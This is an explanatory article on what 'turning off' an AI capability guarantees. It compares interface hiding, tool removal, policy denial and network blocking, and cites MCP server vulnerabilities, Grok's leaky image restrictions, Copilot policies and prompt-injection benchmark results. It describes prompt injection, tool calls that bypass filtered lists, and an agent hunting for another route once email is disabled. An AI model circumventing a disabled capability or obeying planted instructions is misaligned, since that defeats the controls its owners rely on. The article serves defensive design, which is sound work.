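# What it means to disable an AI capability: hiding, tool removal, policy denial and network blocking

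## What does it mean to say that an AI system's capability is off?

A capability of an AI system is an effect the system can bring about, such as sending a message, running a program or changing a document. A language model by itself only produces text. It gains these capabilities when a developer connects it to software that carries out the requests in its output. Many products built this way let a user or an administrator turn particular capabilities off. There are four main ways to turn a capability off. Interface hiding removes a feature from what a person sees but leaves it working. Tool removal takes a function away from the model. Policy denial leaves the function in place but refuses its use, through a written instruction, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones) or a rule in ordinary software. Network blocking keeps a program from reaching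 some or all other computers.

A settings page can show "off" when a capability is hidden, its tool is removed, a policy denies its use, or the network blocks it. The guarantee depends on where the control acts and what still works beyond that point.

"Capability" also has an older, narrower meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still use, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. The two senses are largely unrelated, and an AI system can have a capability in the everyday sense without holding such a ticket.

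### The path of one request

Suppose an accountant runs an AI assistant on her office computer. The assistant has five tools, which are named functions that the model can call and the surrounding software runs. One reads a file, one runs a command, one fetches a web address, one sends email, and one edits a document that she shares with her clients. Her one firm requirement is that no private file reaches an outsider, a kind of leak that security engineers call exfiltration.

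A user asks the assistant, through its interface, to email a client a summary of last month's invoices. The program checks its settings for which tools and rules apply. The harness, the software around the model, then assembles one long text for the model to read. This text contains standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments.

The model replies with a proposed call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence as a stack in which the model sees tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host program executes it, and the result comes back and may influence what the model does next. In the accountant's case, the first call is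 a request for the invoice file. The harness receives it, checks it against any rules it has, may pause for her approval, and then runs the function.

The function runs as a process (a running program), usually with the rights of her own user account. The process has to go through the operating system for almost anything beyond its own memory, such as opening a file, starting another program or making a network connection. The operating system checks the account's rights without any information about the conversation that led to the request. A request to read a local file goes no further than the operating system.

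Sending the email takes a longer route. The request crosses the network, where a firewall or a proxy (a computer that relays traffic for others) can stop it before it reaches the mail provider. The provider checks the credential sent with the request, typically a token stored on the accountant's computer, and sends the message if the token is valid. It cannot tell from the token alone whether the accountant, the model or another program composed the message. The user who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct parties, and Surapani and colleagues single out this separation as a source of problems.

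The result then returns to the harness, which adds it to the text, and the model proposes its next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents by this loop of tool calls. The four controls act at different points along the path.

| Control | Where it acts | What still works beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface hiding | The screen | The tool list, the harness, the process and its rights, the network, the credentials |
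| Tool removal | The tool list, the harness, or both | The other tools, the account's rights on the computer, the network, the credentials |
| Policy denial | The model's instructions, a classifier, or a rule in the harness | The tool, for any call that the refusal misses, and everything below the harness |
| Network blocking | The operating system or a device on the network | Local files and programs, any destination still open, the credentials |

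A developer can remove a tool from the list the model reads or from the harness that runs it. If the developer deletes the email tool only from the list, the model no longer reads about it, but a call that names it anyway may still run. None of the four controls revokes the accountant's token, so the mail provider will accept it from any program that presents it until somebody revokes it separately.

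A request for approval is different again. *Permissions and sandboxing*, course slides from UT Austin, separates two questions about any permission system: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. An approval prompt determines only when the agent must ask. Once the accountant has clicked "yes", the process can access everything it could have accessed without the prompt.

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Its public documentation separates these controls unusually clearly. *Configure permissions* covers the rules about tools, which the program, not the model, enforces. A separate page covers the sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

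### Permission and authority

If the accountant switches off the email tool, the model can no longer send email by calling that tool, but a private file may still reach an outsider another way. Computer scientists describe this difference using the terms "permission" and "authority". Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011), defines a permission as a direct right to invoke the behaviour of some object, such as a file or another program, and authority as the ability to cause effects, directly or through other objects.

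In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to the file in which a Unix computer lists its user accounts, and Bob does not. Bob has permission to talk to Alice, however, and she chooses to write into the file any text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, even though a check of his permissions would find nothing wrong and neither of them has broken a rule. His authority depends partly on the permissions and partly on how Alice behaves, so nobody can determine it from a list of permissions alone. Miller adapted the distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's 1979 work on the transfer of information. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions to replace his informal ones.

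Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, argue that authority is what people care about, whether they want to enable cooperation or limit damage. Their example is a Solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score. On an ordinary operating system, the game can do everything its user can, so it could read her email and sell the contents without exceeding the rights the system gave it.

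The gap has a precise form. Miller compares several sets of access rights, each larger than the one before:

CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

CP is the set of current permissions, which is easy to check. EP is the set of permissions that will eventually exist, since programs can pass rights to one another. EA is eventual authority, which is what the accountant wants to know. Nobody can calculate EA in general, because it depends on what every program involved will do. TA and BA are cautious estimates of it. TA assumes that any program will do for any other whatever its permissions allow, while BA takes into account the known behaviour of a few programs the analyst is willing to rely on. If an effect is missing from TA or BA, it is also missing from EA, so the analyst can rule it out. Absence from CP alone does not rule an effect out, which is why Miller labels that check "unsafe".

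A list of switches on a settings page shows CP, which is the set of tools the model may call now. The accountant's requirement is about EA, because she wants no chain of permitted steps to end with an outsider getting a private file. A model that can still edit the document she shares with clients may be able to leak a file that way, even without the email tool. Working with TA would be safe but very restrictive, since it treats any program with access to both private files and the outside as a leak. BA is the practical choice, but it requires the accountant to decide whose behaviour she will rely on. A short program that strips attachments from outgoing mail might qualify. The model is a poor candidate, for reasons given below.

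Miller adds that permission depends on the layer being examined, while authority does not. In the harness, "run a command" is a single permission that is either on or off, but at the operating system level it covers every file the account can read and every connection it can make. Two administrators examining the same assistant at these two layers could therefore produce accurate lists of its permissions that have little in common.

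Removing a permission can still be useful. If someone switches off email because the assistant keeps offering to send half-finished drafts, removing the tool is enough. It may not be enough when the person wants to prevent an effect and the switch controls only one way of producing it, which is probably the usual case when the concern is privacy or safety.

### What a control needs if it is to hold

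Something has to stop a request at some point on its path, and that place is called the enforcement point. The classic account of what it requires comes from Anderson (1972). *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. Anderson observed that the controls in commercial systems of the day were there "to contain accidents or errors".

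The remedy that the panel favoured was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. It has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It must always operate. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
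3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would also fail the test, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and teams that tried to break into it had succeeded.

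The same test is useful for an AI assistant. Suppose the accountant's only safeguard is an instruction to the model never to send private files. Text that the model reads can change how it behaves, so the safeguard is not tamper-proof. Once a command is running, it can start other programs without consulting the model, so the safeguard does not always operate. And nobody can verify a large model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a probabilistic reference monitor. It might refuse unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker would look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on one.

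A rule in the harness does better because it can be short and an administrator can keep it where the agent cannot edit it. It is weaker on the second requirement because, as UT Austin's slides stress, rules at the tool layer govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. The operating system handles every file a process opens, but it can enforce what the accountant meant by "private" only if someone has translated that into folders and accounts. A modern kernel (the core of an operating system) also runs to millions of lines, which is too large to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. Christodorescu and colleagues regard the choice of layer as an open research problem. Some agents operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes. A policy written in terms of clicks makes no sense, so one recent design applies its rules to the web requests that result from the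 clicks.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles, four of which apply directly to off switches. One is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authorisation may have changed since. A harness that reads its settings only when a session begins has this fault. If the accountant switches email off at noon, the session she opened that morning still has access to it.

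Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults covers cases nobody thought about. They preferred an allowlist, which permits what it names and refuses the rest, to a denylist, which does the reverse, partly because mistakes in an allowlist are easier to discover. If an administrator forgets an entry on an allowlist, something useful stops working and a user complains, whereas a forgotten entry on a denylist leaves something open that nobody may ever notice in normal use. AI agents create many unconsidered cases because the model composes new sequences of calls for every task.

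Least privilege means that each program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller points out that this could mean the fewest permissions or the least authority, and the two can differ enormously. Miller and Shapiro compare two programs that copy a file on a Unix computer. One receives the names of two files, so it needs the right to open any file its user might name. The other receives two files that are already open and needs no further access. An email tool that accepts the name of an attachment is like the first program. A tool that can attach only the file the user has dragged into the window is like the second, and it has far less authority, although both tools might be listed as "send email".

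Agents pose a further difficulty because their task changes from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent posting a comment on one entry in a software project's issue list. It needs access to that page and permission to write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the agent no longer needs write access. A fixed set of switches will therefore nearly always allow more than the current task needs or too little for the next one.

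Psychological acceptability is the principle product designers most easily overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the user's mental image of her protection goals to match the mechanism she has to operate, since she will make errors if she must translate between them. The accountant thinks in terms of files and outsiders, but the settings page lists tools, so she has to translate, and she can't tell from the word "off" whether she has done it correctly.

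### Four sources of failure

How much this matters depends on what the control must guard against. For an AI assistant, there are four main possibilities, and they require controls of different strengths.

An outsider can act on the assistant through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or an attachment. The model then follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the accountant's request and the client's attachment both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks one as a command and the other as material. Filtering out every outside instruction would also break things that users want. Christodorescu and colleagues note that tool descriptions are outside instructions, and so is a remark on one page that the answer is on another. They distinguish harmful cases from useful ones by where the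 instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. They classify it as a variant of the confused deputy, an old problem in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who has none. In Miller's terms, the stranger who wrote the attachment is Bob and the assistant is Alice. The stranger has no account or permissions on the accountant's computer, but can supply text to a program that has many permissions there.

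A user may want the feature back. An employee in the accountant's office who found the email tool convenient has a legitimate account, knows the software and can take as long as he likes. He might also be the computer's administrator, and then he can change most of what would stop him. Anderson's malicious user was in a similar position, though the employee need not be malicious.

Even with no attacker involved and no intent to cause harm, a model can defeat a control while doing what it was built for. When it cannot email the summary, it may look for another way to get it to the client, because finding ways around obstacles is much of what makes an agent useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to fill in the rest. If nobody has told the model why email is off, it cannot tell whether the accountant wanted it off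 or the tool is just unavailable.

Plain error accounts for the rest, such as a mistyped rule, a setting applied to the wrong account, or a bug in the check. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes that open an unwanted path tend to go unnoticed, because people seldom try forbidden paths in normal use. They also distinguished preventing mistakes from providing protection. In their view, a mechanism that someone can deliberately bypass may be very good at preventing mistakes but has little value against a determined opponent. Hiding the email button could well be enough to stop the accountant from sending something by a misplaced click, but it would not stop a prompt injection, which doesn't use the button.

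### The form of a guarantee

"Email is off" leaves out most of what one would need in order to check it. A usable guarantee has this form:

> This party cannot cause this effect by these routes, on these assumptions.

The party might be a stranger whose text the assistant reads, an employee, or the model acting on its own. The effect should be the one the owner cares about, here a private file reaching an outsider, rather than the use of a particular tool. The assumptions usually include a harness and operating system without exploitable flaws, settings that nobody has altered, and credentials that no other program holds. Miller's analysis also assumes that information travels only by overt routes. It excludes covert channels, in which programs pass information by means the system's designers never intended for communication.

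A guarantee in this form is hard to establish because it is a negative claim. Saltzer and Schroeder remark that showing that a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Testing gives only limited evidence. Anderson discussed "tiger teams" that tested computers by trying to break into them. A team that got in had found a flaw, but if a team failed, Anderson wrote, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. At that time, no known team had failed. A vendor's report that testers could not make an assistant send a file therefore deserves some weight, more if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time, but it cannot replace an argument about the routes by which the assistant could send one.

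A control is a security boundary if it separates parties with different levels of trust and is meant to hold against someone trying to cross it. Microsoft defines the term in much this way for its own products. Many useful controls are not meant to be security boundaries. Suppose the accountant's switch removes the email tool from both the tool list and the harness. This guarantees that neither the model nor a stranger writing to it can send a private file by calling that tool, as long as the settings stay the same and the harness works as designed. Her requirement covered every route, not only the email tool, so how far the switch meets it depends on what the other four tools can do.

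## What does hiding a feature in the interface guarantee?

Suppose the maker of the accountant's assistant removes the "Send email" button from the toolbar and changes nothing else. The accountant can no longer click it to start an email. But if she types "email this to the client", the email tool is still in the model's list, so the model proposes a call, the harness runs it, and the mail provider accepts the token. Hiding the button guarantees only that a person using this screen cannot start the feature with that button, as long as nobody changes the screen.

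Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, and users can usually reach the same feature in several ways, such as through a website, a phone app, a panel inside another program, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests directly. Each has its own menus, so removing an icon from one doesn't affect the others. The server will keep accepting the same requests unless someone changes it too.

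### Hiding from the person and hiding from the model

A developer can change the buttons a person sees without changing the list of tools the model can choose from, and vice versa.

If the button disappears but the tool stays in the model's list, the model can still use it when the accountant asks in words, when it infers that the task needs an email, or when a planted instruction directs it to. She may even be worse off, since nothing on her screen now reminds her that the assistant can send email.

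If the developer instead removes the tool from the model's list and leaves the button, the model will seldom call the tool, but a click may still run the function directly. A call that names the tool may also still run. The model might produce the name from its training data, from earlier in the conversation or from text an attacker has planted, and another program might send the call with no model involved.

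### A check made only when the menu is drawn

Web developers call the general flaw broken function-level authorization. A server has this flaw when it lets people run functions their role does not permit, often because the software checks the role only when deciding what to show. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranked it fifth in its 2023 list for APIs. It was also fifth in 2019, as the title of Indusface's *API5:2019 Broken Function Level Authorization* (2023) indicates. WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10* gives another common name for it, "missing function level access control".

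An online shop might let its staff delete customer accounts. When the server builds a page, it checks the visitor's role and includes the "Delete customer" entry only for staff. Clicking the entry makes the browser send a request to the server, which confirms that the sender is logged in and deletes the account. The server does not check the role again, because its developer assumed that only staff could send that request. Any logged-in customer who works out what the request looks like can therefore send it and delete an account.

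*API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* traces the problem to reliance on the client, meaning the browser or app, which the user controls and can replace. The remedy is for the server to refuse every operation by default and allow each one only to the appropriate group of users.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the mistake. A tester who works through the screens finds that staff see the entry and customers do not, as intended. The check fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always operate, but only a request made outside the menu reveals the failure.

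### Filtered tool lists in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The owner of a database or a calendar runs a program called an MCP server, and any compatible harness can connect to it. The harness sends a list request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and arguments. Later, the harness sends a call request with a tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Separate pieces of code usually handle the two requests, so a developer can restrict one and forget the other.

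GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) describes this fault in mcp-server-kubernetes, a server that lets AI agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of computers. The server had three settings for restricting tools. One left only tools that read information, one left out destructive tools, and one left only the tools that the operator named. The project's documentation presented all three as access controls. The advisory calls the control "effectively cosmetic" because the server applied the settings when it listed its tools but ignored them when a call arrived. In tests on a live cluster, the deletion tool was missing from the list under each setting but still worked when called by name.

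The possible damage depended on the rights of the account the server ran under. GitHub notes that development and test installations commonly give that account full administrator rights, and with those rights anyone who could reach the server could take over the cluster. Operators could require a token from each caller, but the token determined only who could connect, so an agent that its operator had limited to reading could still delete things once connected. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

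An agent that called only the tools in its filtered list would never have exposed the problem, so an operator could have run the server for months believing that the setting worked. Version 3.6.0 fixed this by applying the same filter at the start of every call and returning an error for any tool outside the permitted set.

Other MCP servers have enforced limits on some ways of making requests but not others. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* describes mcp-memory-service, which stores information for AI agents and has both a conventional web interface and an MCP interface. The service enforced each token's limits only on the web interface, so a token meant to be read-only could delete stored memories through MCP. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-11719*, MCP Toolbox for Databases enforced limits on each tool for clients using a recent version of the protocol, but not for those using older versions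 that the server still supported.

Documentation does not always make clear whether a setting hides a tool or prevents it from running. Peekaboo, a program that lets AI agents operate a Mac, lets users list which tools to allow or deny. Its *Security & Tool Hardening* guide says these filters apply everywhere the program exposes tools, including the MCP server's registry. If the server looks up every incoming call in that registry, a denied tool cannot run. But the guide does not say what happens to such a call, so an operator who needs to know should call a denied tool on a test machine and see whether the server refuses.

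### Grok's image restrictions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In January 2026, people could use it on the social network X by mentioning the Grok account in a post, opening a Grok tab, or selecting an editing option on images. They could also use it through a separate website and phone app. Over the preceding weeks, users had asked it to undress real people in photographs, including children. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on X.

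On 8 January X restricted the Grok account, and its replies to image requests began to carry a notice that the feature was "currently limited to paying subscribers". The restriction was narrower than the notice suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, understandably described it as a limit on Grok's image generation, but Tech Brew (2026) reported that journalists at The Verge had found simple ways round it on desktop and mobile. According to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*, the editing option within X and the separate website and app still worked without payment. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also found that the standalone app generated images for non-subscribers.

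X announced stricter measures on 14 January. In a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the company said it had acted to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It would also block the generation of such pictures "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in countries where they are illegal. Gizmodo pointed out that the rules now depended on whether a user addressed the account or opened the Grok tab.

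The statement mentioned two places but not the standalone app. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to the app and asked for the women to be shown in bikinis. The app produced short videos of the women undressing, and the reporters could then post such clips on X with no sign of moderation.

X refused requests at some entry points, which isn't strictly the same as hiding a button. But like hiding a button, the control covered only some parts of the interface and left the feature working behind them. If a woman's photograph was on X, someone could still use the standalone app to make a sexualised version appear there, which was the effect that mattered to her. Outside tests can't show how xAI's servers work, so they can't determine whether a common check failed or the company never built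 one.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. A block on generation would not remove existing images, so hosting them is a separate failure from making new ones. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

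### Turning off Copilot in Windows

Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. The first one in Windows opened in a side pane, and Microsoft gave administrators a policy called TurnOffWindowsCopilot. Microsoft writes that under this policy users "won't be able to use Copilot" and that the icon disappears from the taskbar, so it presents the policy as more than hiding. But Microsoft also notes that the policy isn't for the newer Copilot experience, and has deprecated it, so a future release may drop it. Updates in late 2024 replaced the version of Copilot that the policy was written for, but an administrator who turned the policy on before then could still find it switched on today.

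Microsoft now recommends AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which programs people can run. A rule for Copilot prevents the consumer app from installing, and from launching if it is already installed. This is an enforcement point because Windows blocks the program whichever icon the user clicks. However, the rule names only one package, so it doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate app for work and school accounts.

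Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is the clearest example of hiding on the same page. An administrator can leave the chat unpinned for users without a paid Copilot licence and stop Microsoft's apps from asking those users whether they want to pin it. The chat then disappears from the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, Outlook and Teams, but Microsoft states that users can still open it at its web address unless the administrator blocks that address too.

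In April 2026 Microsoft added a policy that uninstalls the consumer app. According to Microsoft's *MC1289507* (2026), the policy works only if the device also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user did not install the consumer app, and nobody has launched that app in the last 28 days. Microsoft also told administrators that users could reinstall the app. These conditions suit the policy's stated purpose of leaving people with a single Copilot app, but they would be odd for a security control because they exempt the people who use the consumer app.

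An icon can also make a disabled feature look available. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users*, a support page from July 2025, describes users of a US government edition who still saw Copilot Chat in Outlook after administrators had withdrawn their licences or blocked the app. The names of settings can mislead too. In its Edge browser, Microsoft is making a policy with "icon" in its name the standard control for Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *RM561041* (2026) adds that the policies for extensions and the sidebar will stop affecting how the chat looks or works.

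### When hiding is enough

Hiding a feature, for example by removing its button, probably stops nearly all unplanned use, because people mostly use what is in front of them. Hiding also reduces confusion, for instance when two apps with almost the same name sit side by side on a taskbar.

Hiding a feature can also indicate what an organisation wants. If an employee notices that Copilot has gone from Outlook, that is a weak hint that his employer doesn't want him to use it, since an update or a fault could have the same result. Microsoft's *MC1434583* describes a more explicit option, which lets administrators add a link to guidance of their choosing, such as the organisation's own policy, for people they have blocked from Copilot Chat. The link doesn't affect access, which the existing app policies still control.

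Hiding a feature is enough by itself if users don't want to get around it and occasional use would do little harm. An office that finds an image generator distracting can remove the icon, and a company can keep an unfinished feature out of its menus until it is ready, if early use would do no harm. Hiding also works well in front of a real check, because users then don't waste time on buttons that the check would block. The menu and the check should use the same rule, as they do in the repaired Kubernetes server, or they may stop matching.

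Hiding a feature is not enough if someone wants it back, if strangers can add text to the model's input, or if a single use would do serious harm. The last two conditions apply to the accountant's requirement about private files.

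## What does removing a tool guarantee?

Suppose the accountant wants the email tool itself removed, along with its button. This could mean any of four changes, each of which stops different people and programs. The developer can leave the tool's definition out of the model's context, which is the text the model reads before each reply, or can make the harness refuse any call that names the tool. An administrator can uninstall the program that sends the mail. The mail provider can revoke the token that the program presents.

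| Where the removal happens | Who or what it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | A model choosing among the tools it has read about | Any call that names the tool anyway, if the harness still runs it |
| The harness | Every call made through that harness, whatever prompted it | Other harnesses and programs on the computer, and the token |
| The computer | Anyone who relied on the installed program, including a person at the keyboard | Other programs that do the same job, a fresh installation, and the token |
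| The credential | Every program that presents it, on any computer | Other credentials for the same service, and anything that needs no credential |

### How far each removal reaches

Leaving out a tool's definition works because a model chooses tools from the descriptions it is given. The omission doesn't change how a call to the tool is handled. The Kubernetes server only hid its deletion tool's definition, so it still ran the tool on request.

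A refusal in the harness applies whether the call came from the accountant's request, the model's own plan or a sentence planted in an attachment. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide at this point whether to authorize each action, instead of relying on broad trust granted when the agent starts. But the harness checks only the calls that pass through it, and a second assistant on the same computer has its own harness and its own list.

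Uninstalling the program stops both assistants if they both relied on it. The removal lasts until someone with permission to install software reinstalls the program, and it may leave the token on the disk, where another program could use it.

The mail provider enforces the revocation of a token, so revoking it also disables any copies the accountant has forgotten about. This can also be the most disruptive option, since her ordinary mail program will stop working too if it uses the same token. Some tools have no separate credential to revoke. The file-reading tool uses the permissions of her own user account, and she can't give those up without losing access to her files.

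OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people can reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A user can pair a Mac with OpenClaw so that the assistant can run programs on it. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users who want to disable this remote execution entirely to set its security policy to "deny" and also remove the pairing. If they only set the policy, loosening one setting later could bring remote execution back.

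### Whole-tool rules in Claude Code

Claude Code's deny rules come in two forms. A rule that names only a tool, such as Bash (the tool that runs typed commands on the computer), removes that tool from the model's context. A rule that adds a pattern, such as one covering commands that delete files, leaves the tool visible, and Claude Code blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Pattern rules are weaker because they depend on how the model words a command, so a differently worded command with the same effect may get past them. A whole-tool rule doesn't have this weakness because it covers every call to the tool, whatever the arguments.

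According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that prompt the user, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't re-enable a tool that a broad rule denies. A denial in any settings file also overrides a permission in any other.

There are two exceptions. First, a rule cannot remove a tool named EndConversation while any other tool remains. Second, a mod, a type of add-on, can approve a call that a deny rule prohibits if the computer has no managed settings (those imposed by an organisation's administrator) and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. On a personal account without managed settings, the guarantee therefore depends on which mods the user has installed.

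When someone adds a whole-tool rule in the middle of a session, the model can't use the tool from its next call on, but the tool's definition may stay in the context because removing it would raise costs. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model again with every request, and the provider charges less for an opening stretch that it has recently processed and stored. Tool definitions sit near the start, so deleting one forces the provider to process everything after it again.

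According to Anthropic's documentation on this storage, the outcome depends on tool search, a feature that lets the model load some definitions only when it needs them. With tool search on, the default for supported models, the definitions in the request do not change and Claude Code refuses the call. With it off, Claude Code deletes the definition from the next request and the user pays for the reprocessing. The model can't use the tool either way, but in the first case it can still read about the tool and may waste a turn trying to call it.

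An administrator could also try to remove a tool by deleting its MCP server from Claude Code's configuration file. The deletion takes effect only after a restart, so open sessions keep the tool, whereas a deny rule stops the next call.

### Rules that match names

A rule that denies a whole tool identifies it by name, but the person who writes the rule usually wants to prevent what the tool does. Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app, has its own tool for running shell commands, with a different name from Claude Code's Bash tool. If an organisation had denied Bash to stop the model running commands, its rule, read literally, would not have covered Cowork's tool. Anthropic therefore made Claude Code apply a denial of the whole Bash tool to Cowork's version as well, and did the same for the tool that fetches web pages.

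A rule that denies Bash also covers Cowork's shell tool, but a rule that allows Bash does not. Claude Code treats some ambiguous server names similarly. If one MCP server is called "reports" and another "reports__v2", a denial that names "reports" also covers "reports__v2", but a permission does not. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Anthropic had to link the two shell tools deliberately, and the next tool with a new name would not be linked automatically. A rule's coverage can also shrink. Until version 2.1.268, denying the web-fetching tool also blocked the model from reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude Code publishes on Anthropic's site. Administrators now need another rule to block those reads. Someone who wrote the original rule to stop the model from reading anything online would have to follow the release notes to learn of the change.

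A rule can also fail if it uses the wrong name for a tool. The tool displayed as "Stop Task" has a different internal name, so a rule that uses the displayed name matches nothing. Claude Code warns about most such rules at startup.

OpenClaw removes some tools from the model's context and refuses calls to others in the harness. In a read-only session, according to OpenClaw, the model does not get the three tools that edit, write or patch files. For the tool that runs programs, a policy instead denies execution when a call arrives. Both measures are necessary because running a program is another way to change a file. According to the same documentation, the tool policy "filters by name, not side effects", so an operator who removes the writing tool but keeps the execution tool has not made the session read-only. The documentation also limits the read-only claim to tools that OpenClaw manages.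 When OpenClaw runs another company's agent inside it, that agent can keep its own tools and permission system.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has separate options for excluding and denying tools. *Allowing and denying tool use* describes "excluded" tools, which the model does not know about, and "denied" tools, which it may try to call without success. GitHub says the reason to exclude a tool is to avoid wasted turns. Another option lists the available tools and disables all others. If a user sets both this list and the excluded list, the program ignores the excluded list, so a tool mistakenly put on both, such as web search, is not excluded.

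New agent tools appear too quickly for anyone to keep a denylist up to date, which strengthens the case for allowlists. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Removal and planted instructions

A model told never to email private files may still do so if an attachment contains a planted paragraph telling it to. If the harness refuses every email call, the email will not be sent, whatever the model decides. Removing only the tool's definition would not give this protection, because the harness might still run the call.

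Permanently removing a tool that the accountant uses every day isn't practical, so researchers have tried removing tools for one task or one step. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is the usual test. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack), along with 629 versions of those tasks with an instruction planted in some of the content. AgentDojo includes a simple tool filter as one of its defences. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, and the agent can use only those.

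In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) retested this filter alongside their own system and the benchmark's other defences, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. The figures are for the most successful of the five attacks they tried, and each is an average over five runs.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
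| Marking tool output as outside text | 15.4% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 11.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| Tool filter | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

Marking the tool output and repeating the request leave every tool in place and change only the text that the model reads. They stopped far fewer attacks than the tool filter did. Neither defence involves telling the model to avoid a particular tool, so this is not a direct comparison between removing a tool and forbidding it, but the result is consistent with removal being more effective.

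With the filter on and no attacker present, the agent's task completion rate fell by about 8 percentage points, probably because the model has to choose its tools before it knows what the work will involve. The filter cut the attack success rate from 56.4% to 4% in the Slack tasks, but only from 36.5% to 11.4% in the banking tasks. Many banking requests probably need the same payment tool that the attacker wants, so the filter can't remove it without also blocking the user's task.

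AgenTRIM chooses tools at each step instead of once at the start. An administrator, or a default rule, first divides the tools into low-risk ones that only read and high-risk ones that change something lasting. The agent then proposes its next calls, and the system responds in one of three ways:

- If all the proposed calls are low-risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool and no high-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, the agent gets exactly the tools it proposed.
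- If the proposal mixes the two, the agent gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk calls again later.

A second language model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far, and can reject the call. This model does not see the agent's reasoning.

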